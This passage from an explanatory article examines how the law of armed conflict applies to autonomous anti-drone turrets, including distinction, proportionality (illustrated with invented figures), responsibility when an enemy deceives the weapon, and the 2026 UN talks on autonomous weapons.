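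A review before the war might have prevented the Tornado accident, because a reviewer with a list of coalition aircraft and their usual approach paths could have noticed that Patriot's criteria were too broad. Certification may mean less for a weapon that keeps learning, as Homeland Security News Wire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* warns.

Under the memorandum's rule on repeat reviews, officials could overlook new risks if they read "material change" to mean only a change in the gun. The software may be unchanged while the enemy has new decoys or a neighboring base has started to fly interceptors. Interim approvals are the better idea. An army could install the gun at once, require an operator to approve every shot, and allow the automatic mode only after testers have tried to defeat it.

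### A defensive shot is still an attack

The law of armed conflict has no special rules for guns that shoot at drones. The main written rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Ukraine and Russia are parties to it, while the United States is not a party but accepts the basic principles as binding custom. The protocol defines an attack as violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so the crew of a turret on a bridge owes civilians the same kind of care as a bomber crew.

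The principle of distinction requires forces to aim only at military targets. A Geran and an unarmed Gerbera decoy are both military targets, so shooting at the decoy wastes ammunition but breaks no law. An airliner or a news crew's drone is normally a civilian object, and forces must do everything feasible to verify what they are shooting at. The gun checks only the criteria in its rule, so the commander must do most of the verification by finding out beforehand what else flies in the area. This is much easier in Kyiv, where there are no civil flights, than beside a working airport.

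The rule of distinction protects civilians but not the shooter's own side, so a Ukrainian turret that shot down a Ukrainian interceptor would not violate it. US policy is broader, because its term "unintended engagement" covers any person or object that the commander or operator did not mean to target.

The protocol also requires feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods, such as warning residents to keep away from their windows and, if the army has them, using shells that destroy themselves in the air. People must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. An operator can't recall a two-second burst, so this duty falls mainly on whoever decides when to arm the gun.

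Defenders must also avoid, as far as feasible, placing military objectives such as turrets in or near densely populated areas. Kyiv has a good justification for placing them there, since the guns have to be close to whatever the drones are attacking. But if two positions protect a power station equally well, planners should choose the one further from housing.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. There is no formula for this comparison, but invented figures can illustrate it. If a gun fires a burst of 26 rounds over a city and one round in 10,000 hits somebody, each burst causes 0.0026 casualties on average. If an armed drone would kill one person on average and a burst stops 28% of them, firing at an armed drone saves 0.28 lives, about 100 times the harm. If less than about 0.9% of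 the drones were armed, the stray rounds would do more harm than the bursts prevented. The earlier cost calculation made a $100 burst worthwhile even when a drone was much less likely to be armed, because it left out where the bullets landed. Lawyers disagree about whether saving one's own civilians counts as a military advantage, so this calculation tests whether firing is sensible more than whether it is legal.

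Falling debris can shift harm from soldiers to civilians. Suppose a Geran drone is heading for an ammunition depot, and the gun can fire while the drone is over a block of flats or two seconds later, when it is over a river. If both shots are equally likely to succeed, the defender should wait. If waiting cuts the chance of a hit from 28% to 10%, the decision depends on what is in the depot and how many people are in the flats.

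### When the enemy causes the mistake

The protocol names decoys as a lawful ruse, so Russia may send any number of plywood decoys. Using civilians to shield an attack is illegal, and so is perfidy, which includes pretending to have civilian status in order to kill. An attacker who hid a strike drone behind an airliner, or gave the drone an airliner's transponder code, could therefore be responsible for the deaths if the defender's gun hit the airliner.

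The defender might also have to answer for civilian deaths if an adversary tricks its weapon into causing them. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties to civilians. An operator who took feasible precautions and was deceived would rarely be guilty of a war crime, which generally requires intent or something close to it. It would be much harder to defend a commander who switched the gun on knowing that its engagement rule would accept an airliner as a target. Published reports of such tricks therefore make later mistakes harder to excuse, because commanders can be expected to know the risk.

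The US directive requires everyone who authorises, directs or operates these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war. Its AI principles also keep personnel responsible for developing and using the software. The directive doesn't explain how to divide blame between the engineer who wrote a rule, the commander who chose its settings and an operator who had a second and a half to object. Military Times reports that Joseph Chapa, a former military officer, urged policymakers at a congressional hearing in September to ask whether investigators can audit a system's decisions afterwards. If investigators have the sensor logs, they can run a fixed rule again and see why the gun fired.

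Governments sometimes compensate victims' families without settling who was to blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the airliner that the Vincennes shot down, but it did not accept legal liability.

### Two more years in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its review conference ran from 16 to 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

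About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The UN conference decides by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked a treaty mandate. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's objections over procedure. A proposal by Brazil and six other countries to start treaty negotiations also failed. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

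No report of the outcome mentions a separate rule for defensive weapons that engage only objects. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that there is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. But the main proposals could still permit an anti-drone gun. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the others. A gun with a fixed rule that fires only at drones would be restricted, not banned. A gun controlled by a general model that changed its own firing rule after each raid might be banned as unpredictable.

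Stop Killer Robots has also focused on weapons that target people or that escape meaningful human control. In 2022, China proposed banning only weapons that have a combination of extreme features, including that nobody can stop them once they start. Such a ban would not affect Phalanx. LB.ua reports that Ukraine was among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol, so its government presumably doesn't expect one to ban its turrets.

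The details of the restrictions could still cause Ukraine problems. In its 2021 position, the Red Cross suggested limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, restricting the time and area of their use, and ensuring that a human can intervene. Sky Sentinel could probably meet those conditions. But the Red Cross also suggested using such weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects, and a turret that selects its own targets in central Kyiv could not comply. The turrets there may already avoid the problem if, as the Air Force's deputy commander told parliament, an operator orders every shot.
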